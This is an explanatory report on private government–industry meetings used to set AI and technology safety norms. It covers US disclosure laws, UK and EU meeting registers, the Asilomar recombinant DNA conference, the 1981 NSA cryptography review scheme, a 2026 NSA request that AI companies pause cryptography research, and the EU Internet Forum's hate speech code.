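# Closed-door meetings between governments and AI companies as a way to set safety norms

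## What a closed-door meeting is, and which disclosure laws reach it

A closed-door meeting is one between officials and companies that the public and press cannot attend and that leaves no full public record. Governments have often used such meetings to settle what AI companies will do about the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The meetings usually produce voluntary commitments, which are promises from a company to a government that no law requires and that carry no set penalty for breaking them. The White House obtained a set of these promises in July 2023, and on September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement there. US officials and researchers took a similar approach in the 1970s and early 1980s, when they worked out limits on gene splicing and on cryptography research without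 waiting for a statute and did part of that work in private.

Executives can make a promise in a meeting without the published drafts and recorded votes that a bill goes through, or the court challenges that the resulting law can face. What outsiders learn about the promise depends on what the participants choose to release and on a handful of disclosure laws. Legislators wrote most of these laws decades ago with other kinds of government business in mind.

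### Four kinds of meeting

Officials and AI companies meet for four main purposes. In a briefing, one side informs the other, as when a company shows what a new model can do or officials warn companies about a threat. In a consultation, officials ask companies what the government should do, for example how an upcoming order should define a dangerous capability. In a bargaining meeting, the two sides negotiate over the companies' own conduct. Officials want a promise, the companies want to soften its terms or get something in return, and both try to agree on a written text. In a follow-up meeting, they discuss progress on an existing promise or fill in details that its text left open.

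One meeting can serve several of these purposes. The label still matters, because US disclosure law treats advice to the government quite differently from an exchange of facts, and the officials who convene a meeting are usually the first to label it.

Meetings also leave different kinds of records. Often the only record is a readout, a short official summary that one of the parties issues afterwards. Its author decides what to include, and readers cannot tell from it what anyone else in the room argued. A signed text is more useful because people can later compare the parties' conduct with its wording, but only if the parties publish it. They may instead produce a framework and keep it private, as the US government did in August 2026 with its framework for reviewing AI models. Other meetings leave only diary entries and private notes.

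### What accountability requires

People who object to such meetings commonly say that they lack accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on the European Union by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, likened the word to a dustbin full of good intentions and vague images of good governance. The paper proposed a narrower meaning that an observer can check against facts. It defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

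The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, but it has to be a specific person or body, because a statement to the world at large gives nobody the chance to cross-examine. The obligation need not be legal; Bovens counted press conferences and voluntary audits.

Scholars disagree about the last element. Some hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility separates "non-committal provision of information" from being held to account. But he preferred the word "consequences", because they can be informal, such as bad publicity or a ruined career, and because the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes mismanagement usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can then press the minister.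 On this view, a company can be accountable for a voluntary commitment that carries no fine, if breaking it would lose the company a contract or its good name and somebody is in a position to notice the breach.

Bovens also excluded transparency and consultation, which governments often offer as accountability. Transparency is a precondition for accountability, but publishing a document does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Consultation does not qualify because it comes before a decision, and accountability in his sense concerns what the actor has already done.

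Closed-door meetings involve two of these relationships. The company answers to officials for its promise, and the officials answer to legislators, courts and the public for what they accepted. One can work without the other. For example, a chief executive who reports to a minister every few months may be under real pressure, even though nobody outside can ask why the minister thought the reports were good enough.

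Five questions follow from Bovens's definition, and they apply to every case from gene splicing onwards:

1. Who attended, and who did not get a seat? Without names, a forum has no one to question.
2. What did the participants agree, and is the text public? Judgement needs a standard.
3. Who checks whether the companies do what they promised?
4. What does a breach cost?
5. Can an outsider contest the result, before a court, a legislature or a regulator?

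Disclosure laws apply mostly to attendance and the text. They do little about checking or cost, and they help outsiders contest a result mainly by giving them facts for a complaint.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The US law that comes closest to regulating these meetings is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, or FACA. Congress passed it because officials were relying on a growing number of outside panels whose work few people could see. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, the Senate committee behind the bill feared that a lack of public scrutiny would let private interests influence federal decisions. Agencies reported 1,021 advisory committees in fiscal year 2023, only 3% of them created by presidential directive.

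The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), broadly defines an advisory committee as any committee, panel, task force, conference "or other similar group" that the President or an agency establishes or utilizes to obtain advice or recommendations. A group's name therefore doesn't determine whether it qualifies. A slide deck from the General Services Administration (GSA), which administers the act, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, summarizes the definition as three conditions: the group has at least one member from outside the federal government, the government controls the group, and the group gives consensus advice.

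A group that meets all three takes on a series of duties, detailed in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the online text of GSA's regulations.

- **Before it meets.** An agency that creates a committee on its own authority must explain in writing why it needs one and announce the committee in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Every committee, including one that advises the President, needs a charter on file that states its purpose, its cost and the official who receives its advice. Its membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view it represents.
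- **When it meets.** A designated federal officer approves or calls each meeting and stays until the end. Notice appears in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead, or later if officials cite national security or exceptional circumstances. Members of the public may attend and may submit written statements.
- **Afterwards.** The minutes must name those present and describe each matter discussed and any resolution. The chair certifies them within 90 days. People can see the committee's papers without filing a formal records request, though the agency may withhold some of them on the grounds that apply to such requests.

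Under FACA, the President or the agency head may close all or part of a meeting on grounds listed in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on the meetings of federal boards. Those grounds include classified information and trade secrets. The President or agency head must give reasons for the decision in writing, and the committee must still keep minutes and issue a summary of its activities at least once a year. Outsiders therefore still learn that the meeting took place and the legal ground for closing it. Most private meetings with AI companies leave much less of a public record.

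They can do so because FACA has wide gaps. For example, it does not cover committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers and employees. A White House task force of officials can therefore deliberate in private about AI companies indefinitely. If it hears from executives without making them members, it can reasonably argue that it is still a federal group taking outside views.

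The gap for individual advice matters more. GSA's *When is FACA applicable* illustrates it with two scenarios. In one, the head of an agency meets a series of senior corporate executives and hears from each how their company handled problems such as downsizing. FACA does not apply, because the official wants individual viewpoints and does not ask the group for a common position. In the other, the official forms the executives into a committee that deliberates and advises. FACA then applies in full, even if the people and the topic are the same. GSA also warns that the more often the same people return, the more likely it is that someone will question whether the act applies, a warning relevant to any standing group of AI executives.

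The current regulations, which took effect on December 16, 2025, go further. Their examples of what falls outside the act include groups that exchange facts with officials, and roundtables, listening sessions and similar meetings where officials seek individual rather than consensus advice. They also include meetings where an agency presents its own views to the private sector or is "assisting the private sector in developing guidance ...". GSA's draft revision two years earlier, *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2023), gave eleven examples, but neither roundtables nor private-sector guidance was among them. GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) presents the wider rewrite as streamlining in line with two of President Trump's deregulation orders.

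Of the four kinds of meeting, bargaining over a pledge does the most to set safety norms but is the hardest to bring under FACA, because a company that promises to test its models is not advising the government. Officials could also say they were helping the industry with its own guidance. That description is less convincing if the government drafted the terms, and it fails if the same executives later make joint recommendations on what the President should order or Congress should pass. A briefing falls outside FACA because it is an exchange of facts. A consultation is covered only if the companies answer as a group. Follow-up meetings that only report progress are not covered, but a regular group that begins proposing policy looks more and more like an advisory committee.

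GSA's list is only an agency's reading of the statute. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that where the founding document does not specify whether the act applies, the agency head or a court decides, often case by case. On November 2, 2026, the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO alleged in their *Complaint* (2026) that a Pentagon panel on future warfare, whose members include technology executives, is an unlawful advisory committee.

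The act does not cover committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee for reasons of national security. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee can normally meet in private too, unless the parent adopts its advice without further deliberation. Where AI safety overlaps with intelligence work, as in testing models for cyberattack skills, the choice of host agency can determine whether any of these duties apply.

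### The Freedom of Information Act

While FACA covers groups, the Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA, covers records. Anyone, including a foreigner or a rival company, can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide, which it can extend in some cases, and must release anything that isn't exempt. For a closed-door meeting, useful records might include the invitation, the attendance list, briefing notes, drafts of a pledge and emails with the companies.

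The act applies only to records that an agency holds, so it does not cover notes that a company's staff took and kept. It also does not require officials to take minutes or answer questions, so it does not cover a conversation that nobody wrote down.

Three of the nine exemptions matter most here. Agencies may withhold properly classified information, which can include test results on a model's ability to help build weapons. They may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information supplied by a company, which would include much of what an AI developer tells officials about an unreleased model. They may also withhold memoranda within and between agencies that record advice and deliberation before a decision. The third exemption protects frank internal argument and can keep drafts of a framework secret long after the final version is in use, though the protection for deliberation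 lapses once a record is 25 years old. Agencies are supposed to release the parts of a document that no exemption covers. Since 2016, they have also had to foresee actual harm to a protected interest before withholding information, unless another law forbids its release. Courts have had to settle how far the deliberative exemption covers letters exchanged with outsiders.

FOIA also does not apply to the President, the Vice President, the President's immediate staff or units whose only function is to advise and assist the President, such as the National Security Council. It does apply to some other presidential offices, including the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Presidential Records Act requires White House records to be preserved, but the public cannot request them until five years after the President leaves office. A meeting can therefore stay out of public view for years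 if the President's staff host it and keep the only records. If a Commerce Department official attends and takes notes back to the department, those notes are agency records and anyone can request them.

Even where FOIA applies, it is slow. Adam Marshall, who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, called it broken in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026). Requests reached a record 1.7 million in fiscal year 2025, a million more than a decade earlier, and the backlog was also the largest ever. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Marshall reports that many journalists have stopped using FOIA for any project with a shorter deadline than a book. Requests may eventually show how a pledge came about, but outsiders who want to influence its text cannot count on getting records before negotiations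 end.

### Rulemaking, and the exemption of Congress

Notice-and-comment rulemaking, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, would give outsiders a say before a rule is final. An agency that wants to bind companies publishes its proposal, invites written comments from anyone, considers them, and issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, and people it harms can challenge it in court. Officials may still meet companies privately during the process, but the proposal, the comments and the agency's reasons are on record.

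These duties apply to binding rules. General statements of policy and rules on military and foreign affairs do not need notice and comment, and an agency can skip the procedure for good cause. The President is not an agency under the act and can sign an executive order without inviting comments. A voluntary commitment avoids the whole procedure because it imposes no legal obligations. It appeals to governments and companies partly because it is fast, but consumer groups, academics and smaller competitors have no right to see a draft.

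None of the three acts applies to Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act explicitly excludes Congress from its definition of an agency, and FOIA builds on that definition. FACA, which regulates groups that advise the executive branch, uses it too, according to the U.S. Code. Senators and representatives can therefore invite AI executives to a private session without a charter, balanced membership or minutes, and nobody can use FOIA to demand the notes. House and Senate rules generally open committee hearings to the public, but hosts can avoid those rules by not calling the gathering a committee meeting.

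### Meeting lists in the UK and the EU

Britain and the European Union disclose that a meeting took place, whether or not the group involved was giving advice.

In the UK, the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rulebook for ministers, commits departments to publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, traditionally every quarter. Each entry gives the minister, date, organisation and purpose. Departments publish similar lists for their most senior officials. The lists cover both briefings and bargaining, whether or not the meeting produces consensus advice. But the purpose may be described in only a few words, such as a discussion of AI policy, the list can come out months after the meeting, and it includes no minutes. The Code is also not a statute, and the prime minister decides what happens to a minister who ignores it. Anyone who wants to know what was said has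 to try the UK's Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for policy formulation and commercial interests.

Companies and other interest groups that want to influence EU policy enter their goals, the laws they track and an estimate of what they spend in the EU's Transparency Register, and they accept a code of conduct. To encourage registration, the European Commission, the EU's executive, says that commissioners, their close advisers and senior officials should meet only registered interest representatives. They must also publish the date, participants and subject of each meeting, as a rule within two weeks. Since January 2025, this duty has applied to all Commission managers and has included publishing minutes. These rules require much more disclosure than the British lists, and they cover the individual conversations that FACA leaves out. Officials can still withhold an entry to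 protect certain interests, and the rules do not cover contacts with national governments or with staff below management level, who often do the detailed drafting.

The United States has no general law requiring officials to disclose their meetings with companies. The Obama and Biden administrations released White House visitor logs, but this was a policy that a later administration could drop. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that lobby must file quarterly reports listing the issues they lobbied on and the agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. The reports omit the names of the officials they met and the dates of the meetings.

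## Voluntary limits on gene splicing and cryptography research, 1975 to 1981

American molecular biologists in 1975 and cryptographers in 1981 agreed to limit their own work before any law required it. Companies played only a small part in either episode, but both show what can happen to a voluntary rule after the invited group that wrote it has disbanded. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, made the biologists' rule a condition of its grants, and a committee that met in public took over revising it. The cryptographers' rule remained a request from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. In 2026 the NSA reportedly made a tougher request to AI companies.

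### The Asilomar conference

Scientists make recombinant DNA by combining genetic material from two sources. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put such DNA into bacteria, which copied it each time they divided. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, using *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that escaped bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg shelved the plan.

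In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in which they asked researchers around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. The moratorium had no legal force, but no one is known to have broken it.

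The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. History of Information's *The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Takes Place* reports that 150 scientists attended over four days, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025), staff from government agencies came to learn whether the work needed regulation, and life-science companies also sent representatives. The organisers chose the guests, most of whom did this research or might soon start. Almost no one represented laboratory technicians or people living near the laboratories.

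Asilomar was only partly a closed-door meeting. The public could not attend, but reporters could if they agreed to stay to the end and publish nothing until the conference was over. Readers therefore got detailed accounts of the arguments only after the participants had voted, when it was too late to object to a draft.

The organisers also limited the agenda. David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the five organisers, told participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic alteration of human beings. The remaining topic was the danger that an engineered organism might escape from a laboratory and harm someone.

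### Matching containment to risk

Nobody at Asilomar could measure the danger of gene splicing. Working groups had prepared proposals on different classes of experiment, and the participants disagreed about them for most of three days. Some, including the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, resisted formal rules. Lederberg worried that guidelines meant to be flexible would become fixed in law.

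Two things helped the group agree. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, championed using bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This would provide a second barrier if someone spilled a flask or ignored a procedure. On the third evening, lawyers explained that an infected technician could sue, and that legislators might step in if scientists failed to act. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning the group voted on it part by part, and a large majority approved it.

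*Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers' statement, appeared in *Science* that June. Its central rule was that containment should be part of the design of every experiment and as strict as the estimated risk required. The statement set out four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and for each combined physical barriers, such as safety cabinets and sealed rooms, with biological ones, such as Brenner's weakened bacteria. Researchers were still to put off a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The scheme let most research resume without anyone having to settle how dangerous it was, and researchers could move an experiment to another level as they learned more.

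### The move to a public committee

NIH had already set up the advisory committee that the 1974 letter asked for. It soon became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and it first met the day after Asilomar ended. As a federal advisory committee, it was subject to FACA, so the public could normally attend its meetings.

Openness affected the committee's text. In the summer of 1975 the committee produced a draft that many biologists considered weaker than the Asilomar statement, and dozens of them signed a petition against it. The committee adopted a stricter version in December. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, then held a public hearing in February 1976, where critics from outside the field could testify. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), his later history of the episode, opens by recalling the conference as "both exciting and confusing".

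NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes them as a direct result of the conference, though the drafts had been through more than a year of revision. The guidelines kept the Asilomar principle and specified four grades of laboratory, three grades of weakened host and a list of forbidden experiments. Universities had to set up their own biosafety committees, and scientists who broke the rules could lose NIH funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in an attempt to treat two patients abroad without the required approvals. NIH investigated, and Cline lost several grants.

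The committee began as a group of scientists and slowly added outsiders. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, enlarged it and gave more of its seats to people from law, ethics, public health and other fields. It was still advisory, but someone who disliked a decision could now read the proposal and challenge it in person.

### Cambridge and the companies

Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately risky recombinant DNA experiments, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings in June and July 1976. Scientists argued on both sides in front of television cameras. The city council asked for a pause on the riskier work and had the city manager appoint a review board of residents. Its members included a nurse, a structural engineer and a nun, and none of them did such research.

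The board took testimony for months and reported in January 1977 that the work could go ahead with precautions beyond those of NIH, including extra tests of the bacteria and a city committee to oversee safety. The council put the recommendations into an ordinance the next month. Lay people had reached much the same answer as the experts, which weakens the claim that the subject was too technical for them. The ordinance was legally binding on anyone who did such work in the city, whoever funded it.

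NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money from grantees, but it could not enforce them against companies that funded their own research. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover private laboratories, but none passed. Companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily. In 1980 NIH added a procedure that let them register projects and submit them for review, with protection for trade secrets. The review committee closed parts of its meetings to discuss these submissions. The public process therefore covered less of the technology as it became commercial.

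### The dispute over Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy at Tufts University who sat on the Cambridge review board, developed the criticism in a 1982 history. He argued that the most important decision came before anyone voted, when the organisers defined the issue as laboratory safety, which made molecular biologists look like the natural people to settle it. On his account, even a full transcript would not have fixed the problem, because the programme left out questions about who should control the technology and whether some uses were wrong.

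Berg replied that the agenda was narrow because experiments were waiting, the meeting lasted only four days, and human gene therapy was a distant prospect that people could debate when it came closer. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he added that scientists had won public trust because the people calling for caution had the most to gain from going ahead. He also noted that researchers had since done vast numbers of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

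The safety record doesn't show how much the rules achieved. NIH relaxed them sharply from the late 1970s and no harm followed, so the original danger was probably small. Berg's argument about speed is more convincing, because a meeting that also had to agree on weapons and human heredity might have produced nothing. But even a meeting limited to laboratory safety could have included more people with other interests, so the short agenda doesn't explain why the organisers invited so few.

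Berg also doubted that others could easily repeat Asilomar, since most of the biologists in 1975 worked at publicly funded institutions. In a 2008 essay, he warned that scientists should seek agreement with the public early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field, as they now do in frontier AI.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

While NIH was writing its guidelines, academics began publishing strong new encryption methods. This worried the NSA, which reads foreign communications and protects American ones. Foreign governments could use the published research to protect their messages better or to find weaknesses in American codes.

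The first confrontations over cryptography were clumsy. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how an NSA employee, giving only a home address, wrote to an engineering society in 1977 to warn that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. The society went ahead, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency was behind the letter. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device but received a secrecy order that threatened him with two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after a public outcry.

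Inman wanted more control than these laws gave. In a rare public speech, quoted in Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, he told critics of the agency's power that "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little". By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying export rules to publications was unconstitutional, so the NSA had a strong reason to seek a voluntary arrangement.

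At the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, paid for it. Wallerstein describes nine members: mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. They included Davida and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. Wallerstein does not record whether outsiders could attend the meetings, but the results were public. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) presented them to computer scientists in the main journal of their professional society. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) was examining the same dispute and gave it a long chapter in its December 1980 report to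 the Speaker.

The group first considered a compulsory system, in which authors would have to send the NSA every paper on cryptography before publication. It rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They accepted the need for some restraint only as a working hypothesis. They also thought that researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme, which they proposed in 1981 as a trial:

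1. The NSA would consult the technical societies, decide which research areas the scheme covered and invite authors to submit their manuscripts.
2. An author who agreed would send the paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, cut or delay it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
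5. Whatever the outcome, the author and the journal could still publish.

The 2026 pre-release review of AI models, in which the government tests a model before the public can use it, resembles this scheme.

Davida alone voted no and wrote a minority report against any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also warned that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could use the group's report to argue that controls were necessary.

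By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme, a large share for a field that then produced fewer than 100 a year. It saw a security problem in only two. Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction, but does not say what the authors changed. The figure leaves out papers that authors kept to themselves and topics that they dropped, which were among Davida's fears. The NSA also worried that the scheme might let a "blockbuster" paper through, because journals could be considering it while the agency was still reading it.

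The scheme also worked in unusual conditions. Wallerstein noted that only a few dozen researchers worked on cryptography, that most of them knew each other, and that one government agency understood the subject thoroughly. Some of the limits on these researchers were less voluntary. In 1980 the NSF required the cryptographer Leonard Adleman, as a condition of a grant, to send it any potentially classifiable results first and to wait up to 60 days before publishing them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the wording and negotiated a milder version for its own researcher, Ronald Rivest.

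Relations between academics and the government remained poor. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists review clauses in research grants and NSA review of material for open meetings among the causes of conflict. In 1989 a paper on codes circulated despite official objections, and Davida told *The New York Times* that the NSA had "bullied the academic community" (quoted in MDWiki's *George Davida*). Review was still voluntary then for researchers without government funding, contrary to Davida's main prediction.

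### The NSA's request to AI companies in 2026

AI has since made the blockbuster result a practical concern. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two new attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One weakened a proposed digital signature scheme and the other a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher, but neither affected systems in use. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre about other discoveries, which showed unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The talks had been going on since the summer.

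On December 2 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. The next day *The New York Times*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the agency had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. This summary of the story comes from Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

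Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) answered some of the questions in a joint statement on December 5. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the results and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not mention a pause or a request for one.

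*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The Reuters sources also said the NSA had shown the companies proposed rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit what customers could do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

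The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had published an objection to any slowdown, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Goldwasser welcomed coordination with security agencies and agreed that researchers should take care over disclosing flaws in systems people use, but argued that this justified delaying publication, not discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and no government can assume that a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has an interest in the argument, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but it matches long-standing practice in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it with approval, which was awkward because they had reportedly stopped the research.

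On a podcast broadcast on December 6, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates placed Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

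There was a reasonable case for keeping the first conversations private, because a detailed public warning could have pointed attackers to the weaknesses before anyone had time to replace the affected systems. Even the general announcement of December 2 caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. This reasoning supports secrecy about the technical findings, and perhaps about the timing of the warning, but it applies less well to the terms of a research pause or to draft rules for a whole industry. In 1981 cryptographers could read the proposed scheme and Davida's objections to it, and an author who disagreed with the NSA could take the dispute to a review panel. By early December 2026 the NSA had published neither its request nor its proposed rules, and no one had reported a way for a researcher to appeal. FOIA requests are unlikely to reveal much soon, since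 many of the agency's records on the subject are probably classified.

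## Government meetings with social media companies, 2015 to 2024

In the 2010s officials in Brussels and Washington began asking social media companies to remove more terrorist propaganda, hate speech and election falsehoods. The scientists at Asilomar and in the cryptography study group had limited their own research, but any promise the companies made would mostly restrict their users, who did not attend the meetings. Some critics of these meetings thought the companies were steering the government, while others thought the government was coercing the companies.

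### The EU Internet Forum

The European Commission prepared the EU Internet Forum quietly, starting with a dinner for ministers and internet companies in October 2014, hosted by Cecilia Malmström, then the home affairs commissioner. Two preparatory meetings followed in 2015, and the Forum opened on December 3. The Commission's press release *EU Internet Forum* (2015) lists Ask.fm, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter as the companies that sent senior staff. They met EU interior ministers, the police agency Europol, the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator and representatives of the European Parliament. The stated goal was a "joint, voluntary approach" to finding and dealing with harmful material.

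The European Commission's home affairs department ran talks on terrorist content, and its justice department ran separate talks on hate speech. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, collected papers from both in *EU Internet Forum against terrorist content and hate speech online* (2016). EDRi was never invited to the terrorism meetings, but it got into two hate speech meetings in early 2016 after months of complaints and requests for documents.

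On May 31, 2016, the European Commission published a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Google's YouTube. The companies had been negotiating its terms with officials behind closed doors since December 2015, according to Eurasia Review's *Google, Microsoft, Twitter And Facebook Agree To Remove Hate Speech Online*. The three-page code contained 12 voluntary commitments. The main one was to review most valid reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts if necessary. Reviewers would check posts against the company's own terms of service first, and against national law only where necessary.

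EDRi and another rights group, Access Now, left the Forum the same day, saying the Commission had kept civil society out of the negotiations over the text. They also objected that companies would check posts against their own terms before checking them against the law. EDRi (2016) explained that a company that deletes a post under its own terms never has to establish whether the post was illegal, and may also delete lawful but controversial posts. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on free expression only if the law provides for them, and EDRi thought the code probably breached it because officials had obtained such limits through a private agreement. Google, quoted by Fortune (2016), responded that it had always banned illegal hate speech and already reviewed complaints efficiently.

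The terrorism talks produced a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints computed from terrorist images and videos. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced it in December 2016, days before the Forum's second high-level meeting, where companies presented it as an industry initiative. When one company removes a terrorist image or video, it can add the file's hash to the database. The others compare new uploads with the database and decide under their own rules what to do with a match. The companies later handed the database to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a body they founded in 2017. The system spares firms from each having to find the same video, but it can also spread one firm's mistake to the rest, and the public cannot inspect the database.

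### What the document requests brought out

EDRi requested the Forum's papers under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission released agendas, invitations and minutes, many with names and passages blacked out. The longest dispute was over two planning papers, a note to the commissioner dated June 10, 2015 and a concept note for the launch. In November 2015 the Commission agreed to release only parts of them.

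EDRi complained in February 2016 to Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies but cannot overrule them. O'Reilly's staff inspected the papers, and in June O'Reilly told the Commission that its case for secrecy looked weak. It had not shown how publication would harm public security, or what the "external influence" was that it feared. O'Reilly (2016), in *Complaint 292/2016/PMC*, passed on the Commission's reply, which gave four main reasons:

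- Terrorists could read about planned measures and find ways around them.
- Company executives could become targets. Supporters of Islamic State had already threatened the heads of Facebook and Twitter.
- Officials needed to consider options without outside pressure, and several of the events they considered never took place.
- If the public saw the plans before the companies had seen and endorsed them, the companies would lose confidence in the Forum and might stop cooperating.

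The first two reasons are plausible for withholding details of how platforms detect propaganda, but much less so for withholding a list of topics. The fourth concedes a good deal to the critics, because it meant that the companies' approval should come before the public's knowledge. EDRi's *Complaint ref. 292/2016/PMC* (2016) pointed out that officials must have already shared some of the contents with the companies, so the outside pressure they wanted to avoid could only come from everyone else. When accused of shutting out civil society, the Commission replied that it worked with a centre of expertise on radicalisation, which it had set up itself.

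The Commission also admitted that it had blacked out several words in one paper while releasing the same words in the other. O'Reilly issued a decision in July 2017, more than a year after the companies signed the code. By then, EDRi could use whatever it obtained to criticise the text, but it was too late to change it.

### The removal figures

The Commission checked whether the companies kept their promise on hate speech. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes the method. For about six weeks a year, civil society groups reported posts they considered illegal, at first posing as ordinary users. If a company ignored a report, the groups sent it again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports the platforms treat as more reliable. The groups recorded each response, and the Commission published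 the totals.

The first two rows below come from the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019), and the others come from the Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
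| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

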